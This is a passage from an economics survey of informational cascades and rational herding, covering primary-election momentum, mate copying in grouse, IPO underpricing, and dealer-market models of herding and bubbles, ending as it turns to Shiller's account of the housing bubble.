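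To separate these motives, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite surveys that ask people how much they like each candidate. With other factors held constant, people rated a candidate more highly after seeing favourable poll results. Tactical voting doesn't explain this, because a tactical voter has no reason to like the likely winner more. Still, people might warm to a winner without learning anything about their abilities.

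*Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries* (Knight and Schiff, 2010) uses daily polls from the 2004 Democratic contest. In its model, a candidate gains momentum only by doing better in an early state than people expected. If everyone expects a candidate to win a state easily, later voters learn little from the victory about what voters there know. Knight and Schiff found that John Kerry benefited from surprising early wins and took votes from Howard Dean. As a result, early voters had up to five times as much influence on the choice of candidate as late ones.

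A much larger set of data from 2016, however, contains scant evidence of momentum. *Knockout blows or the status quo* used more than 325,000 interviews to track daily support for the candidates, and defined momentum as any effect of an election result beyond existing trends. Vanderbilt University's *The momentum myth* (2019), a summary of this research by the political scientist Josh Clinton, adds that a different order of states would probably not have changed the nominee.

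The two findings could both be right. Election results should matter less to voters who already know the candidates well, and Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump were far better known at the start of 2016 than Kerry was in 2004. But two contests are too few to test this explanation.

Voters' need to coordinate makes the problem harder. If two candidates hold similar positions, their supporters may split the vote and let a third candidate win. Once early results show which of the two is stronger, the other's supporters have a good reason to switch, even if their opinion of the candidates hasn't changed. *Learning and Coordination in the Presidential Primary System* includes both this effect and learning about candidates' quality in a model fitted to the Democratic and Republican primaries from 2000 to 2012. In the model, voting in sequence reduces vote-splitting in the later states, but voters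 may unite behind a poor candidate.

The 2004 study therefore supports the idea that voters learn from surprising results, at least in one contest. None of these studies shows that voters would have ignored strong evidence of their own, and a candidate's lead in the polls can't show it either.

### Animals that copy

Animals can't talk or read about potential mates, which rules out some rival explanations for why they choose the same ones. Male sage grouse gather at a display ground, where females come to choose a mate, and a few males get most of the matings. The females could agree simply because they all recognise the same good males.

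Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put a stuffed female bird on the territory of an unattractive male, and more females then entered it. Since the researchers had placed the bird there, the male's own qualities can't explain the increase. But the experiment measured only visits, and a female might enter for company or safety and still mate elsewhere.

A 1991 observational study of live grouse also found that females copied one another, even after allowing for several other influences on males' success. The females' choices of mate were highly unanimous, but only weakly related to visible features of the males or their territories. A popular male may keep females waiting and may run low on sperm, so a payoff externality discourages copying. This makes learning a more plausible explanation for it.

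Birds may also choose where to live by observing where others have settled. Whitethroats, which are small songbirds, prefer to settle near earlier arrivals, even though neighbours compete for food and mates. Several territorial species form clusters that the quality of the sites doesn't explain. Newcomers may take the presence of others as a sign that the area has plenty of food. If so, the somewhat arbitrary choices of a few early settlers could determine where the others settle.

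The stuffed-bird experiment is the best evidence of copying among these examples, and a cascade could produce the females' unanimous choice of males with no obvious advantages. But researchers can't observe a grouse's private signal, and a female may have noticed something about a male that they failed to measure. She may also copy others only when she has no strong preference of her own, so her choice would still depend on what she knows.

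## How prices help or prevent cascades

Someone who buys a share because others have bought it usually pays more than they did, which is why Bikhchandani and colleagues were cautious about applying their 1992 model to bubbles.

A higher price does not always deter imitators. The 1992 paper notes that a first takeover bid for a company often attracts rival bids, even though it raises the price rivals must pay. Apparently what they learn from the first bid outweighs the extra cost. Whether imitation is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the price rises compared with how much each purchase reveals, and imitation is most attractive when the price can't rise at all.

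### Share offerings at a fixed price

American companies are in this position when they first sell shares to the public. The law requires them to sell every share in the offering at the same price, so they can't charge more if early demand is strong or less if it is weak. Welch built his 1992 model of cascades for these offerings.

Bikhchandani and colleagues give a simple version of it in their survey. The values and signals are the same as in the binary example, and the company doesn't know what its shares are worth. It sets a price and offers one share to each investor in turn until it has sold all the shares. Investors who are indifferent between buying and not buying will buy.

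Suppose signals are right 60 per cent of the time and the price is 0.50, which is what the shares are worth on average. If the first investor has a good signal, she buys. The second then buys even if his signal is bad, because the two signals cancel and he values a share at exactly 0.50. Everyone after him also buys, and the offering sells out. If the first investor refuses and the second has a good signal, he buys, and the third is in the same position as the first. But if the first two both refuse, even a good signal raises the third investor's valuation only to 0.40, so she refuses too, as does everyone after her. The offering fails 34 per cent of the time. Even if the shares are really worth 1, it fails 21 per cent of the time.

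The company can avoid this risk by charging 0.40. An investor with a bad signal and no other information values a share at 0.40, so the first investor buys whether her signal is good or bad, and everyone else does the same. If the company charged 0.41 instead, a first investor with a bad signal would refuse, and the chance of selling out would fall from 100 per cent to 66 per cent. Demand is so sensitive to price that giving up 0.10 per share is better than risking failure, even for a company that wants only to maximize its average revenue. Welch's model therefore offers an explanation of why new shares tend to sell for less than their price once trading begins.

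Underpricing stops being worthwhile when investors have better information. A bad signal then lowers an investor's valuation further, so the company has to offer a larger discount to get everyone to buy. The next table shows the average revenue per share in a large offering at three prices. Any other price up to p brings in less than at least one of these three, and nobody buys above p.

| Signal precision (p) | Price of 1 − p, which everyone accepts | Price of 0.50 | Price of p |
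|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

In this version, the guaranteed sale is the best choice only if signals are right less than about 68 per cent of the time. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, the company does best to charge 0.90, even though the offering then sells out only 45 per cent of the time and fails whenever the first investor refuses.

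Welch also considers companies that know more about their own prospects than investors do. A company with good information may set a price so high that its offering sometimes fails. Its offering is less likely to fail at that price than one from a company with bad information, because investors are more likely to receive good signals about it. The high price can therefore show investors that the company is confident.

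### Lopsided demand in Tel Aviv

If investors follow one another, demand for an offering should be very strong or very weak, and seldom in between. Amihud, Hauser and Kirsh (2001), in *Allocations, Adverse Selection and Cascades in IPOs*, looked for this pattern in 284 initial public offerings (IPOs) on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange between November 1989 and November 1993. In nearly every oversubscribed offering, all investors received the same fraction of what they ordered, so this fraction is a good measure of demand.

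In 142 of the offerings, exactly half, investors received less than 5 per cent of what they had ordered, and in another 73 they received at least 95 per cent. Only 69 fell in between. The median offering attracted orders for about 21 times what was on sale.

Most of these offerings had, in effect, a fixed price. A minority set a fixed price outright, and the rest held auctions with a maximum price. In 77 per cent of the auctions, demand pushed the price to the maximum.

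Amihud and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with cascades, but they note that pricing mistakes could also produce it. If investors never watched one another but all thought a company's shares were worth about 10, then at a price of 8 they would order far more shares than were on offer, and at 12 almost none. It is also unclear how much the investors could see of what others decided. They placed their orders on a single morning, and the fraction of each order that would be filled became public only at the end of that day. They had known the price, or the range of possible prices, for a week, so they may have talked to one another or to brokers, but the data do not show what they learned.

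The offerings were cheap on average. Six days later, investors who had received shares were 12 per cent ahead of the market, and there was no sign of prices falling back over the next five months. Companies may have been underpricing to start buying cascades, as in Welch's model, but the economist Kevin Rock had explained underpricing without imitation in 1986. In his theory, well-informed investors order only the good offerings. Everyone else gets a small part of the good offerings and a large part of the bad ones, so they will buy only if new shares are cheap on average.

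The Tel Aviv figures fit Rock's theory well. Investors typically received 1.3 per cent of their order when the price later rose relative to the market, and 92 per cent when it fell. Someone who placed the same order in every offering would have done about 1.2 per cent worse than the market, even though the shares themselves gained 12 per cent on average.

These figures also point to a disadvantage of joining a crowd that the simple cascade model leaves out. Investors who followed the crowd into the most popular offerings received so little of what they ordered that they earned practically nothing. Amihud and colleagues conclude that, given the time and effort involved, investors would have done better to avoid these offerings. Rationing thus discourages imitation much as a higher price would.

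From December 1993, new rules required auctions without a maximum price. Hauser, Yaari and colleagues (2006), in *Initial public offering discount and competition*, compared offerings under the two systems and found that both rationing and herding disappeared after the change. This would happen if investors had been following one another because the price could not rise, but also if they had only been reacting to pricing mistakes, since an auction without a maximum price corrects those too.

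### A seller who can change the price

A seller who can change the price after every decision has some control over what buyers reveal. Bose, Orosel and colleagues (2007), in *Monopoly pricing in the binary herding model*, study a single seller who knows no more about the product than the public does. Each buyer has a good or a bad signal, so only two prices are worth considering. At the higher price, a buyer purchases only with a good signal, so the decision reveals the signal. Every buyer purchases at the lower price, whatever their signal, so nobody learns anything from the decision.

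Suppose the product is worth 1 or 0 with even odds, costs nothing to make, and signals are right 70 per cent of the time. The higher price is 0.70 and the lower one 0.30. Half of all buyers would pay 0.70, so the higher price brings in an average of 0.35, which is better than 0.30 even for a seller who cares only about the next sale. After two purchases at the higher price, the social belief is 0.845. The seller can now charge 0.93 and sell 64 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.59, or charge 0.70 and always sell. An impatient seller charges 0.70, which starts a buying cascade, while a patient one may keep the price high a little longer to learn more.

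The seller gains from this learning because the lower price has to be one that a buyer with a bad signal will accept. When the product is equally likely to be good or bad, that price is 0.20 below its average value. If people were already 99 per cent sure that the product was good, one bad signal would hardly change their minds, and a discount of 0.013 would be enough.

In Bose and colleagues' model, prices tend to start high and fall on average. Eventually the seller almost always settles on a price that everyone accepts or, if the product costs too much to make, leaves the market. More patient sellers let buyers reveal more information before this happens. According to the survey, the public learns the product's true value in the limiting case where the seller values a future sale as much as one today.

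The seller has reason to charge the high opening price only if later buyers can see what earlier ones paid. If they see only how much the seller has sold, the seller has reason to start low instead, because a low price increases sales and later buyers may mistake those sales for evidence of quality. Bose and colleagues attribute this result to Ramon Caminal and Xavier Vives's earlier model of two competing sellers.

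### When the price reflects what each trade reveals

Cascades can survive a changing price in these models because a single seller sets it. In a stock market, competition forces the price to reflect what traders reveal. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) write that a fixed price may be a reasonable assumption for foreign companies investing directly in a country with a fixed exchange rate, but not for trading in shares or bonds.

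A simple example shows how a change in price can prevent a cascade. A share is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, its price is 0.50, and each trader's private signal is right 70 per cent of the time. Ann buys, so everyone can infer that her signal was good, and the price rises to 0.70. If Bob's signal is bad, he values the share at 0.50 and won't buy it. If his signal is good, he values it at 0.845 and buys.

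Ann's purchase raises Bob's valuation whichever signal he has. But the price has already risen by as much as her purchase justifies, so he has no reason to copy her. Someone without a signal would be indifferent between buying and selling at 0.70, so Bob's own signal determines which he does.

The example leaves out whoever sold the share to Ann. That person received 0.50 for a share whose expected value, given that Ann wanted to buy it, was 0.70. Nobody could afford to keep making such sales. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom addressed this problem in a 1985 model that later work on herding adopted. In the model, a dealer called a market maker quotes two prices before each trade. Traders can buy at the ask and sell at the bid, which is lower. Dealers compete, so they make no profit on average. The ask must therefore equal the asset's expected value given that the next trader wants to buy,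 and the bid must equal its expected value given that the next trader wants to sell.

If every trader had a signal, the dealer would have to ask 0.70 at the start, the asset's full value to someone with a good signal. Informed traders would have nothing to gain, and trading would stop. The model therefore adds noise traders, who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a sudden need for cash. The dealer earns from them what he loses to informed traders.

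### A worked example

Suppose that half of the traders are informed, with a signal precision of 0.7, and that the other half buy or sell at random with equal probability. The asset is worth 1 or 0, with even odds at the start. As long as informed traders follow their signals, the probability that the next trader buys is:

if the asset is worth 1: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

if the asset is worth 0: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4

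A purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 1 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A good signal multiplies them by 7/3. The purchase is weaker evidence because it may have come from a noise trader. The first ask is 0.60 and the first bid is 0.40. An informed trader with a good signal values the asset at 0.70, so she buys. If her signal is bad, she values it at 0.30 and sells. An informed buyer gains 0.10 on average, and a noise trader who buys loses 0.10 on average. The two kinds of buyer are equally common at this point, so the dealer breaks even.

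After one purchase, the expected value is 0.60, and the dealer moves the bid to 0.50 and the ask to 0.69. An informed trader with a bad signal now values the asset at 0.39 and sells it for 0.50, while one with a good signal values it at 0.78 and buys it for 0.69, so both still follow their own signals. The table extends the calculation to a longer run of purchases.

| Purchases so far | Expected value from past trades | Bid | Ask | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Value to a trader with a good signal |
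|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

After three purchases, a trader with a bad signal thinks the asset is worth 0.59. If its price had stayed at 0.50, she would buy it despite her signal, and a cascade would begin. But the dealer now offers her 0.69 for it, so she sells.

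The same thing happens however long the run of purchases becomes. Whatever the current odds, the dealer multiplies them by 1.5 to set the ask, while a trader with a good signal multiplies them by 7/3, so she always values the asset above the ask. Similarly, a trader with a bad signal always values it below the bid. The size of these gaps depends on the number of noise traders, but the gaps never close completely as long as there are some.

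Every trade therefore still reveals some information. If the asset is worth 1, a hundred trades will typically include about 60 purchases and 40 sales, and the 20 extra purchases raise the odds that it is worth 1 to over 3,000 to 1. In the adopt cascade, with the same signal precision but a fixed cost, the odds never exceeded 49:9.

The price can still be badly wrong for a while. If the asset is worth 0, there is about a 9 per cent chance that purchases will at some point outnumber sales by six, which raises the expected value to 0.92. In hindsight, the rise and subsequent fall might look like a bubble. But someone who knew only the past trades could not have expected to profit by betting against the price at its peak, and informed traders with bad signals would have kept selling as the price rose. Their sales eventually bring the price back down, whereas in a wrong cascade at a fixed price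 nobody acts on a bad signal.

### Why a cascade would cost the dealer money

The economists Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky proved in 1998 that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. If traders and dealers are uncertain only about the asset's value, informational cascades cannot occur, and the price converges to the true value.

Bikhchandani and colleagues explain why by considering what would happen if a cascade did begin. Suppose it begins after one purchase in the example, when the asset's expected value is 0.60. Every informed trader now buys, whatever her signal. A purchase is then equally likely whether the asset is worth 1 or 0, so the dealer learns nothing from it. Only noise traders sell, and they sell at random, so he learns nothing from a sale either. Since neither trade changes the expected value, the bid and the ask must both be 0.60. But an informed trader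 with a bad signal values the asset at 0.39, so she would follow her signal and sell at 0.60 rather than buy, and there is no cascade.

To keep her buying, the dealer would have to lower the ask to 0.39. He would then lose 0.21 on each sale, since the asset is worth 0.60 on average. He couldn't recover this loss from the noise traders who sell to him, because competition forces him to pay them the full 0.60. The seller in Bose and colleagues' model can afford to start a cascade with a low price because buyers will pay more for the product than it costs to make, but a competing dealer has no such margin.

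A selling cascade fails for the same reason. To make even a trader with a good signal want to sell, the dealer would have to bid more than the asset was worth on average.

The argument assumes that the dealer knows how many traders are informed and how good their signals are, that trading has no cost apart from the gap between bid and ask, and that the asset is worth the same to everyone.

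## How rational herding can still misprice an asset

Economists have built models that drop each of the assumptions under which a dealer's changing prices prevent informational cascades. In some of these models the price is wrong for only a few trades, while in others it can stay wrong until news arrives from outside the market.

Much of this work concerns trade herding, which is weaker than a cascade. A trader herds in this sense if her signal would have led her to sell at the start, but she buys once other people's purchases have raised the price, or the reverse. Other traders may still follow their own signals, so trades can keep revealing information while she herds.

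### When the dealer does not know whether anything has happened

In the basic model, everyone knows that something has affected the asset and is unsure only whether the effect is good or bad. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, add uncertainty about whether anything has happened at all. Usually nothing has, and the asset is worth 0.5. Occasionally an event makes it worth 1 or 0. Informed traders know whether there has been an event, and if so, each has a signal about its effect. The dealer doesn't know whether there has been an event or what effect it had.

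Suppose events happen one time in a thousand, good and bad ones are equally likely, and signals have a precision of 0.7. Half of the traders are informed, and the other half are noise traders who buy, sell or do nothing with equal probability. At first, informed traders follow their signals if there has been an event and stay out if there hasn't. The chance that the next person buys is then:

after a good event: 0.5 × 0.7 + 1/6 = 0.517

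after a bad event: 0.5 × 0.3 + 1/6 = 0.317

after no event: 1/6 = 0.167

Two people now buy in a row. The dealer thinks they were probably noise traders, so he hardly changes his price. An informed trader with a bad signal knows that there has been an event, so she takes the purchases more seriously. In her view, the odds that the event was good are:

(0.517/0.317)² × 3/7 = 1.14

That is a probability of 0.53. She would have sold at the start, when she valued the asset at 0.30, but now she buys.

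| Purchases so far | Ask | Value to a trader with a bad signal | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.30 | Sells |
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.41 | Sells |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.53 | Buys |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.53 | Buys |
| 4 | 0.568 | 0.53 | Stays out |

While informed traders herd, they all buy whether the event was good or bad. Each purchase makes the dealer more confident that an event has occurred, but nobody can learn from it whether the event was good. The trader with a bad signal therefore still values the asset at 0.53, and she stops buying once the ask exceeds that. In this example, the herd lasts for two purchases and moves the price by about 0.02.

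Avery and Zemsky conclude that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because market participants allow for how little the herd's trades reveal. The herd also forms only if the dealer is very slow to suspect an event. If events happened one time in ten, two purchases would raise the price to 0.60, so the trader with a bad signal would still sell.

### When nobody knows how well informed the others are

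To produce a bubble, Avery and Zemsky add a third kind of uncertainty. Nobody knows for certain whether the market is well informed or poorly informed. In either case, some informed traders know the asset's exact value and others have only a weak signal. Most informed traders know the exact value in a well-informed market, while most have only a weak signal in a poorly informed one.

Romano (2009) describes their numerical simulation step by step in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*. Events are rare, but if one happens the market is very likely to be well informed. In the simulated case, an event has happened and the market is poorly informed. A run of purchases begins, and at first the price stays close to 0.5 because the dealer doubts that an event has happened. Traders with weak signals start to buy regardless of their signals. Eventually the dealer concludes from the many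 purchases that an event has happened. Since he expects traders to be well informed after an event, he takes the purchases as proof of good news, and the price jumps to nearly 1. At that price the traders with weak signals stop buying, and trading goes quiet. The dealer would expect well-informed traders to keep buying, so the quiet eventually convinces him that the market is poorly informed, and the price falls back to nearly 0.5.

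A rough calculation shows why both movements are so abrupt. In it, half of the traders are still noise traders, and the dealer starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that there has been good news in a well-informed market. Two thirds of arriving traders will buy if there has been such news, compared with one sixth if nothing has happened, so each purchase multiplies the odds by four. The first four purchases raise the price only from 0.50 to 0.51, but the next four raise it to 0.93.

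Now suppose the price has reached 0.995 because the dealer thinks the market is 100 times as likely to be well informed as poorly informed. If it is poorly informed, the asset is worth about 0.5 on average. Two thirds of the people who arrive now do nothing in a poorly informed market, compared with a sixth in a well-informed one. Each person who does nothing therefore multiplies the odds that the market is poorly informed by four. Two such people lower the price to 0.93, and five lower it to 0.54.

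The error can thus be nearly half the asset's maximum value, but it lasts only until the dealer notices that trading has dried up. It is also very rare. Romano reports Chamley's objection that the bubble requires both an unlikely state of the world and a particular sequence of traders. A poorly informed market has to be unlikely in advance, or the dealer would not have mistaken it for a well-informed one.

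### Signals that point to extremes

According to Park and Sabourian (2011), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, trade herding needs at least three possible values of the asset and a "U-shaped" signal, which is more likely at both extremes than in the middle. It doesn't need rare events or doubts about other traders. A "hill-shaped" signal, which is most likely in the middle, can make a trader a contrarian, who switches to trading against the recent price movement.

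One of their examples is a bank whose competitor has just collapsed. The bank may collapse too, be unaffected, or thrive by taking over the competitor's customers, and its shares are worth 0, 0.5 or 1 respectively. One trader might learn that the bank is closely involved with the failed one, which suggests that it will be either badly hurt or greatly helped. Suppose the probability of this signal is 0.5 if the bank will collapse, 0.3 if it is unaffected and 0.4 if it will thrive. Another trader has evidence that the two banks have little to do with each other, and the probabilities of that signal in the same three cases are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2.

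The next table shows how the two traders value the shares as the public's beliefs change. It ignores the gap between bid and ask.

| Public probability of collapse, no effect, thriving | Price | Value with the U-shaped signal | Value with the hill-shaped signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 (sells) | 0.45 (sells) |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.70, after many purchases | 0.83 | 0.84 (buys) | 0.70 (sells) |
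| 0.02, 0.18, 0.80, after more purchases | 0.89 | 0.90 (buys) | 0.78 (sells) |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05, after many sales | 0.18 | 0.13 (sells) | 0.23 (buys) |

Both traders sell at the start because both signals are, on balance, slightly bad news. After many purchases, almost nobody expects the bank to collapse, and the likely outcomes are that it is unaffected or thrives. The first trader's U-shaped signal favours thriving over no effect, so she now buys at a much higher price than the one at which she would have sold at the start. After many sales, the likely outcomes are that the bank collapses or is unaffected. The second trader's hill-shaped signal favours no effect, so he buys while the price is falling.

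With only two possible values this reversal can't happen, because a signal that favours the lower value always favours it. Park and Sabourian prove that with three values a trader herds only if her signal is U-shaped and acts as a contrarian only if it is hill-shaped. Conversely, if some signal is U-shaped and not exactly balanced between the extremes, somebody will herd in some circumstances, provided there are enough noise traders. Noise traders matter because the gaps between price and valuation are small, only about 0.01 in the second row of the table, so without many of them the dealer's ask could be high enough to deter the herder.

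This result also changes the explanation of Avery and Zemsky's first example. A bad signal there can appear after a bad event or, by mistake, after a good one, but never when nothing has happened, so it is an extreme case of a U-shaped signal. Park and Sabourian argue that this shape causes the herding, and that uncertainty about whether an event has happened matters only because it produces the shape. They show that traders would still herd if every signal could occur in every state, so that informed traders could not be certain an event had happened.

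Their herds can also move prices much further. Suppose signals can be ranked from worse news to better (the monotone likelihood ratio property), as in the 1992 model. Every purchase then makes the lowest value less likely relative to each of the other two, which gives the herder more reason to buy. The longer the run of purchases, the more sales it takes to stop her. If almost everyone starts out expecting the middle value, a herd can begin when the price is close to that value and continue until the price is close to the maximum. Contrarian trading, however, tends to end itself, because contrarians who buy in a falling market push the price back up.

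Park and Sabourian find that herding and contrarian trading both make prices react more strongly to individual trades, though one might expect contrarians to steady prices. The comparison is with a market in which traders can't see what others have done and so never change sides. During a buying herd, the dealer knows that people with the U-shaped signal are buying. Since that signal is more common when the bank will thrive than when it is unaffected, a purchase is better news than it would be if those people were selling. A sale is worse news for the same reason. The gap between bid and ask also widens, which makes trading more expensive for everyone. Park and Sabourian suggest that prices may therefore move less when traders submit orders without seeing one another's, as they might during a trading halt.

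The price in these herds can be badly wrong, but only as often as the dealer's probabilities imply. He makes correct use of past trades, so when he puts the chance of collapse at 2 per cent, the bank does collapse in 2 per cent of such cases. In the third row of the table, the price is 0.89, but there is an 18 per cent chance that the bank is unaffected and its shares are worth 0.5, which would make them overvalued by 0.39. Traders with the best and worst signals never change sides, and their trades eventually bring the price to the true value. But herders can make up nearly all of the informed traders, and they slow the correction if they are following a false trend.

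### Trading costs and sudden releases of information

Trades can stop revealing information altogether if each one costs a fixed amount, such as a broker's fee. A signal is worth acting on only if it moves a trader's valuation away from the price by more than the fee. As the public becomes more certain, each signal moves her valuation less.

Suppose an asset is worth 1 or 0, each trader's private signal is right with probability 0.7, and each trade costs 0.05. When the price is 0.50, a signal moves a trader's valuation by 0.20, so she trades. When the price is 0.96, a good signal raises her valuation only to 0.98 and a bad one lowers it only to 0.91. Both changes are smaller than the fee, so informed traders stay out whatever their signals, which is an informational cascade. Noise traders go on trading, but their trades reveal nothing about the asset's value, so the dealer leaves the price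 at 0.96. The asset is worthless in one such market out of 25, and the price then stays wrong because no informed trader sells.

With a fixed fee, the price can get stuck near 0 just as easily. In Romano's own 2007 model, dealers pay a cost for each order, and this symmetry disappears if the cost is proportional to the price. At 5 per cent, the cost of trading an asset priced at 0.04 is only 0.002. A good signal raises a trader's valuation to 0.09, so she buys, and her purchase helps to correct the price if it is too low. If the asset can be worth little enough in the bad state, trading can therefore stop only when the price is high. These cascades are more likely to end in crashes than in sudden rises.

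Lee showed in 1998 how such a crash might happen. In his model, as Romano describes it, a new trader arrives in each round and can choose when to trade and how much. She pays a fixed cost only for her first trade, and the size of that trade reveals her signal exactly. As the public grows more certain, traders with middling signals decide that trading isn't worth the cost, and later those with stronger signals do too. They stay in the market without trading, so the price reflects none of what they know.

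Then someone arrives with a signal strong enough to justify trading against the prevailing view. Suppose her trade lowers the public's belief from 0.96 to 0.80. Ordinary signals are worth acting on again, because a bad one would lower a trader's valuation to 0.63. Everyone who has been waiting trades at once. If 20 people were waiting and the asset is worthless, about 14 of them have bad signals and six good ones. Together these signals lower the public's belief from 0.80 to less than 0.01. Lee called this an informational avalanche.

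The avalanche corrects an error that built up while the market was quiet. If the asset had been worth 1, about 14 of the 20 would have had good signals, and the price would have risen to almost 1. Romano therefore objects that the mechanism Lee proposed to explain crashes has no particular tendency to produce them. A more serious objection is that the dealer must accept all the orders in a round at a price he set beforehand, even as they reveal that the price is wrong. A dealer who could adjust his price during the round would do so after the first few orders, and the huge volume of trading would probably never occur.

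### Traders with different reasons to trade

Learning can also stop while informed traders are still trading. In a 2008 model by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, which Park and Sabourian summarise, traders have reasons to buy or sell besides the asset's value. For example, one trader may want the asset to offset another risk, and another may need to sell it. As the public becomes more certain of the asset's value, private signals matter less and these other reasons eventually outweigh them, so trades no longer reveal those signals.

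Suppose the asset is worth 0.05 more to half of the informed traders and 0.05 less to the other half. With the same signals as before and a price of 0.96, the first group buys because it values the asset at 0.96 or more even after a bad signal. The second group sells because it values the asset at no more than 0.93 even after a good signal. The dealer learns nothing about the asset from these trades, so the price does not change. If the differences are 0.10 instead, the price stops moving as soon as it reaches 0.91, and about one in 11 assets at that price is worthless. An outsider would not see the quiet trading found in Romano's and Lee's models.

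Different attitudes to risk can have the same effect. Décamps and Lovo (2006) assume that traders dislike risk, that dealers don't mind it, and that traders arrive already owning some of the asset. A trader who holds more of it than she would like has a reason to sell even if her signal is good. Once her signal can barely change her valuation, she sells whether it is good or bad. The result requires a minimum trade size. If she could sell any amount, she would sell slightly less with a good signal than with a bad one, and the dealer could infer her signal from the amount. Romano considers the model's predictions for real markets weak, because they also depend on what traders already own. If traders arrived owning none of the asset, learning should never stop.

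A third private reason to trade is reputation. Romano describes a 2008 model by Amil Dasgupta and Andrea Prat in which fund managers' pay depends partly on how able they seem, and a manager who trades against her predecessor seems less able. When the price is already accurate, managers can make little profit from a signal, so they copy one another to protect their reputations.

In a later version with Michela Verardo, the dealer has no competitors and can exploit fund managers' concern for their reputations. He knows that a manager with a good signal will pay extra to be seen buying what others have bought, so he sets the ask above the asset's expected value given past trades. A competitive dealer could not charge this much. Traders who use their own money and have no reputation to protect refuse to buy at such a price. Assets that fund managers keep buying become too expensive and lose value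 later.

### When investors can choose when to act

In *On the Robustness of Herds*, V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe (2002) defend the original cascade model against two objections: that herds of investment disappear if people can invest any amount, and that they disappear if people trade at market prices. They argue that both objections hold only when investors act in a fixed order. If investors can choose when to act, the herds return.

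In one model, many investors can each invest once in a risky project and cannot withdraw. The project pays nothing if conditions are bad, but if they are good, it pays more to those who invest earlier. Each period, one randomly chosen investor receives a private signal about conditions. The project is worth investing in given investors' initial beliefs, but not after one bad signal.

At first, investors without a signal wait a period to see what the newly informed investor does. If her signal is good, she invests. The others infer her signal and all invest in the next period. They gain nothing by waiting longer, because everyone else is investing at the same time and there will be nothing more to observe. Even a bad signal of their own would only return their belief to its starting level, where investing is still worthwhile. If the first signal is bad, nobody invests, and a second bad signal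 in a row stops everyone from ever investing. If a good signal follows the bad one instead, beliefs return to their starting level.

With even odds at the start and signals that are right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that everyone invests when conditions are bad is:

0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.38

The chance that nobody invests although conditions are good is 0.3² / 0.79, or 11 per cent. Someone who followed only her own signal would invest in a bad project 30 per cent of the time, and these investors are more likely to make that mistake. They accept the risk because delay is costly and the return is high if conditions are good.

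Letting investors choose any amount doesn't prevent herding, as long as they gain little from adjusting the amount to better information compared with what they lose by waiting. If investors moved in a fixed order, this freedom would prevent herds of investment but not herds of no investment. Nobody can invest less than zero, so after two bad signals the next investor invests nothing, whether their own signal is good or bad. Chari and Kehoe also consider investors who can tell one another their signals. Honest communication prevents herds when the order is fixed, but not when investors can choose when to invest and the first to act earn slightly more.

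*Financial Crises as Herds* (Kehoe and Chari, 2003), the published version of this argument, models a financial crisis as a herd in which no one invests, such as when foreign investors all stay away from a country after a few bad signs. Such a crisis does not require a wrong price. Park and Sabourian point out that prices in the model are efficient and that the herding is in capital investment outside the financial market. Investors put too much or too little money into projects because they act before more information comes out, while the price correctly reflects what is already public.

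### Which errors last

The models differ most in whether trades keep revealing information once people start to imitate.

| What the model adds | Do trades still reveal information about value? | Largest error | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about whether there has been an event | Little during the herd | Herding itself adds very little | After a few trades |
| Doubt about how informed others are | Yes, through the volume of trading | About half of the asset's maximum value | In a crash, once trading goes quiet |
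| U-shaped signals | Yes | Large, over a long run of trades | Gradually, as others trade on their signals |
| Trading costs | No | Large but uncommon, in either direction | With outside news or an avalanche |
| Private values or dislike of risk | No | Large but uncommon, in either direction | Only with outside news |
| Reputation and a dealer without competitors | Partly | A premium on what managers buy | When the asset's value becomes known |
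| Free choice of when to invest | Not from investment once a herd starts | Too much or too little investment | When the state of the economy becomes known |

Trading costs, private values and risk aversion can all keep an asset overvalued for a long time, but the price does not keep climbing because it gets stuck when trades stop revealing new information. Long climbs occur with U-shaped signals, where trades keep revealing information and eventually correct the price. Avery and Zemsky's bubble has both a steep rise and a crash, but it is brief and extremely unlikely. None of the models produces only crashes. Proportional trading costs come closest, since they let the price get stuck when it is high but not when it is low. In Chari and Kehoe's model with a fixed order and flexible amounts, only investment can collapse in a herd.

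A long rise followed by a long overvaluation would therefore need at least two of these mechanisms, one after the other. For example, U-shaped signals could push the price up, and trading costs could then keep informed sellers out of the market.

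## Whether cascades explain actual market bubbles

American house prices rose sharply between 2000 and 2006, then fell until the average price, after inflation, was no higher than in 2000. In March 2008, while prices were still falling, the Yale economist Robert Shiller used the 1992 cascade model in a newspaper column to explain why so many people had missed the danger. In that model the cost of adopting never changes, but house prices had risen fast during the boom.

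### Shiller's argument

Shiller (2008), in *How a Bubble Stayed Under the Radar*, asks why even most experts did not recognise the bubble. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve during most of the boom, had told audiences there was only "froth", many small local bubbles that could not threaten the whole economy. Shiller did not believe all these people were stupid, so he looked for a way rational people could get caught up in a bubble.

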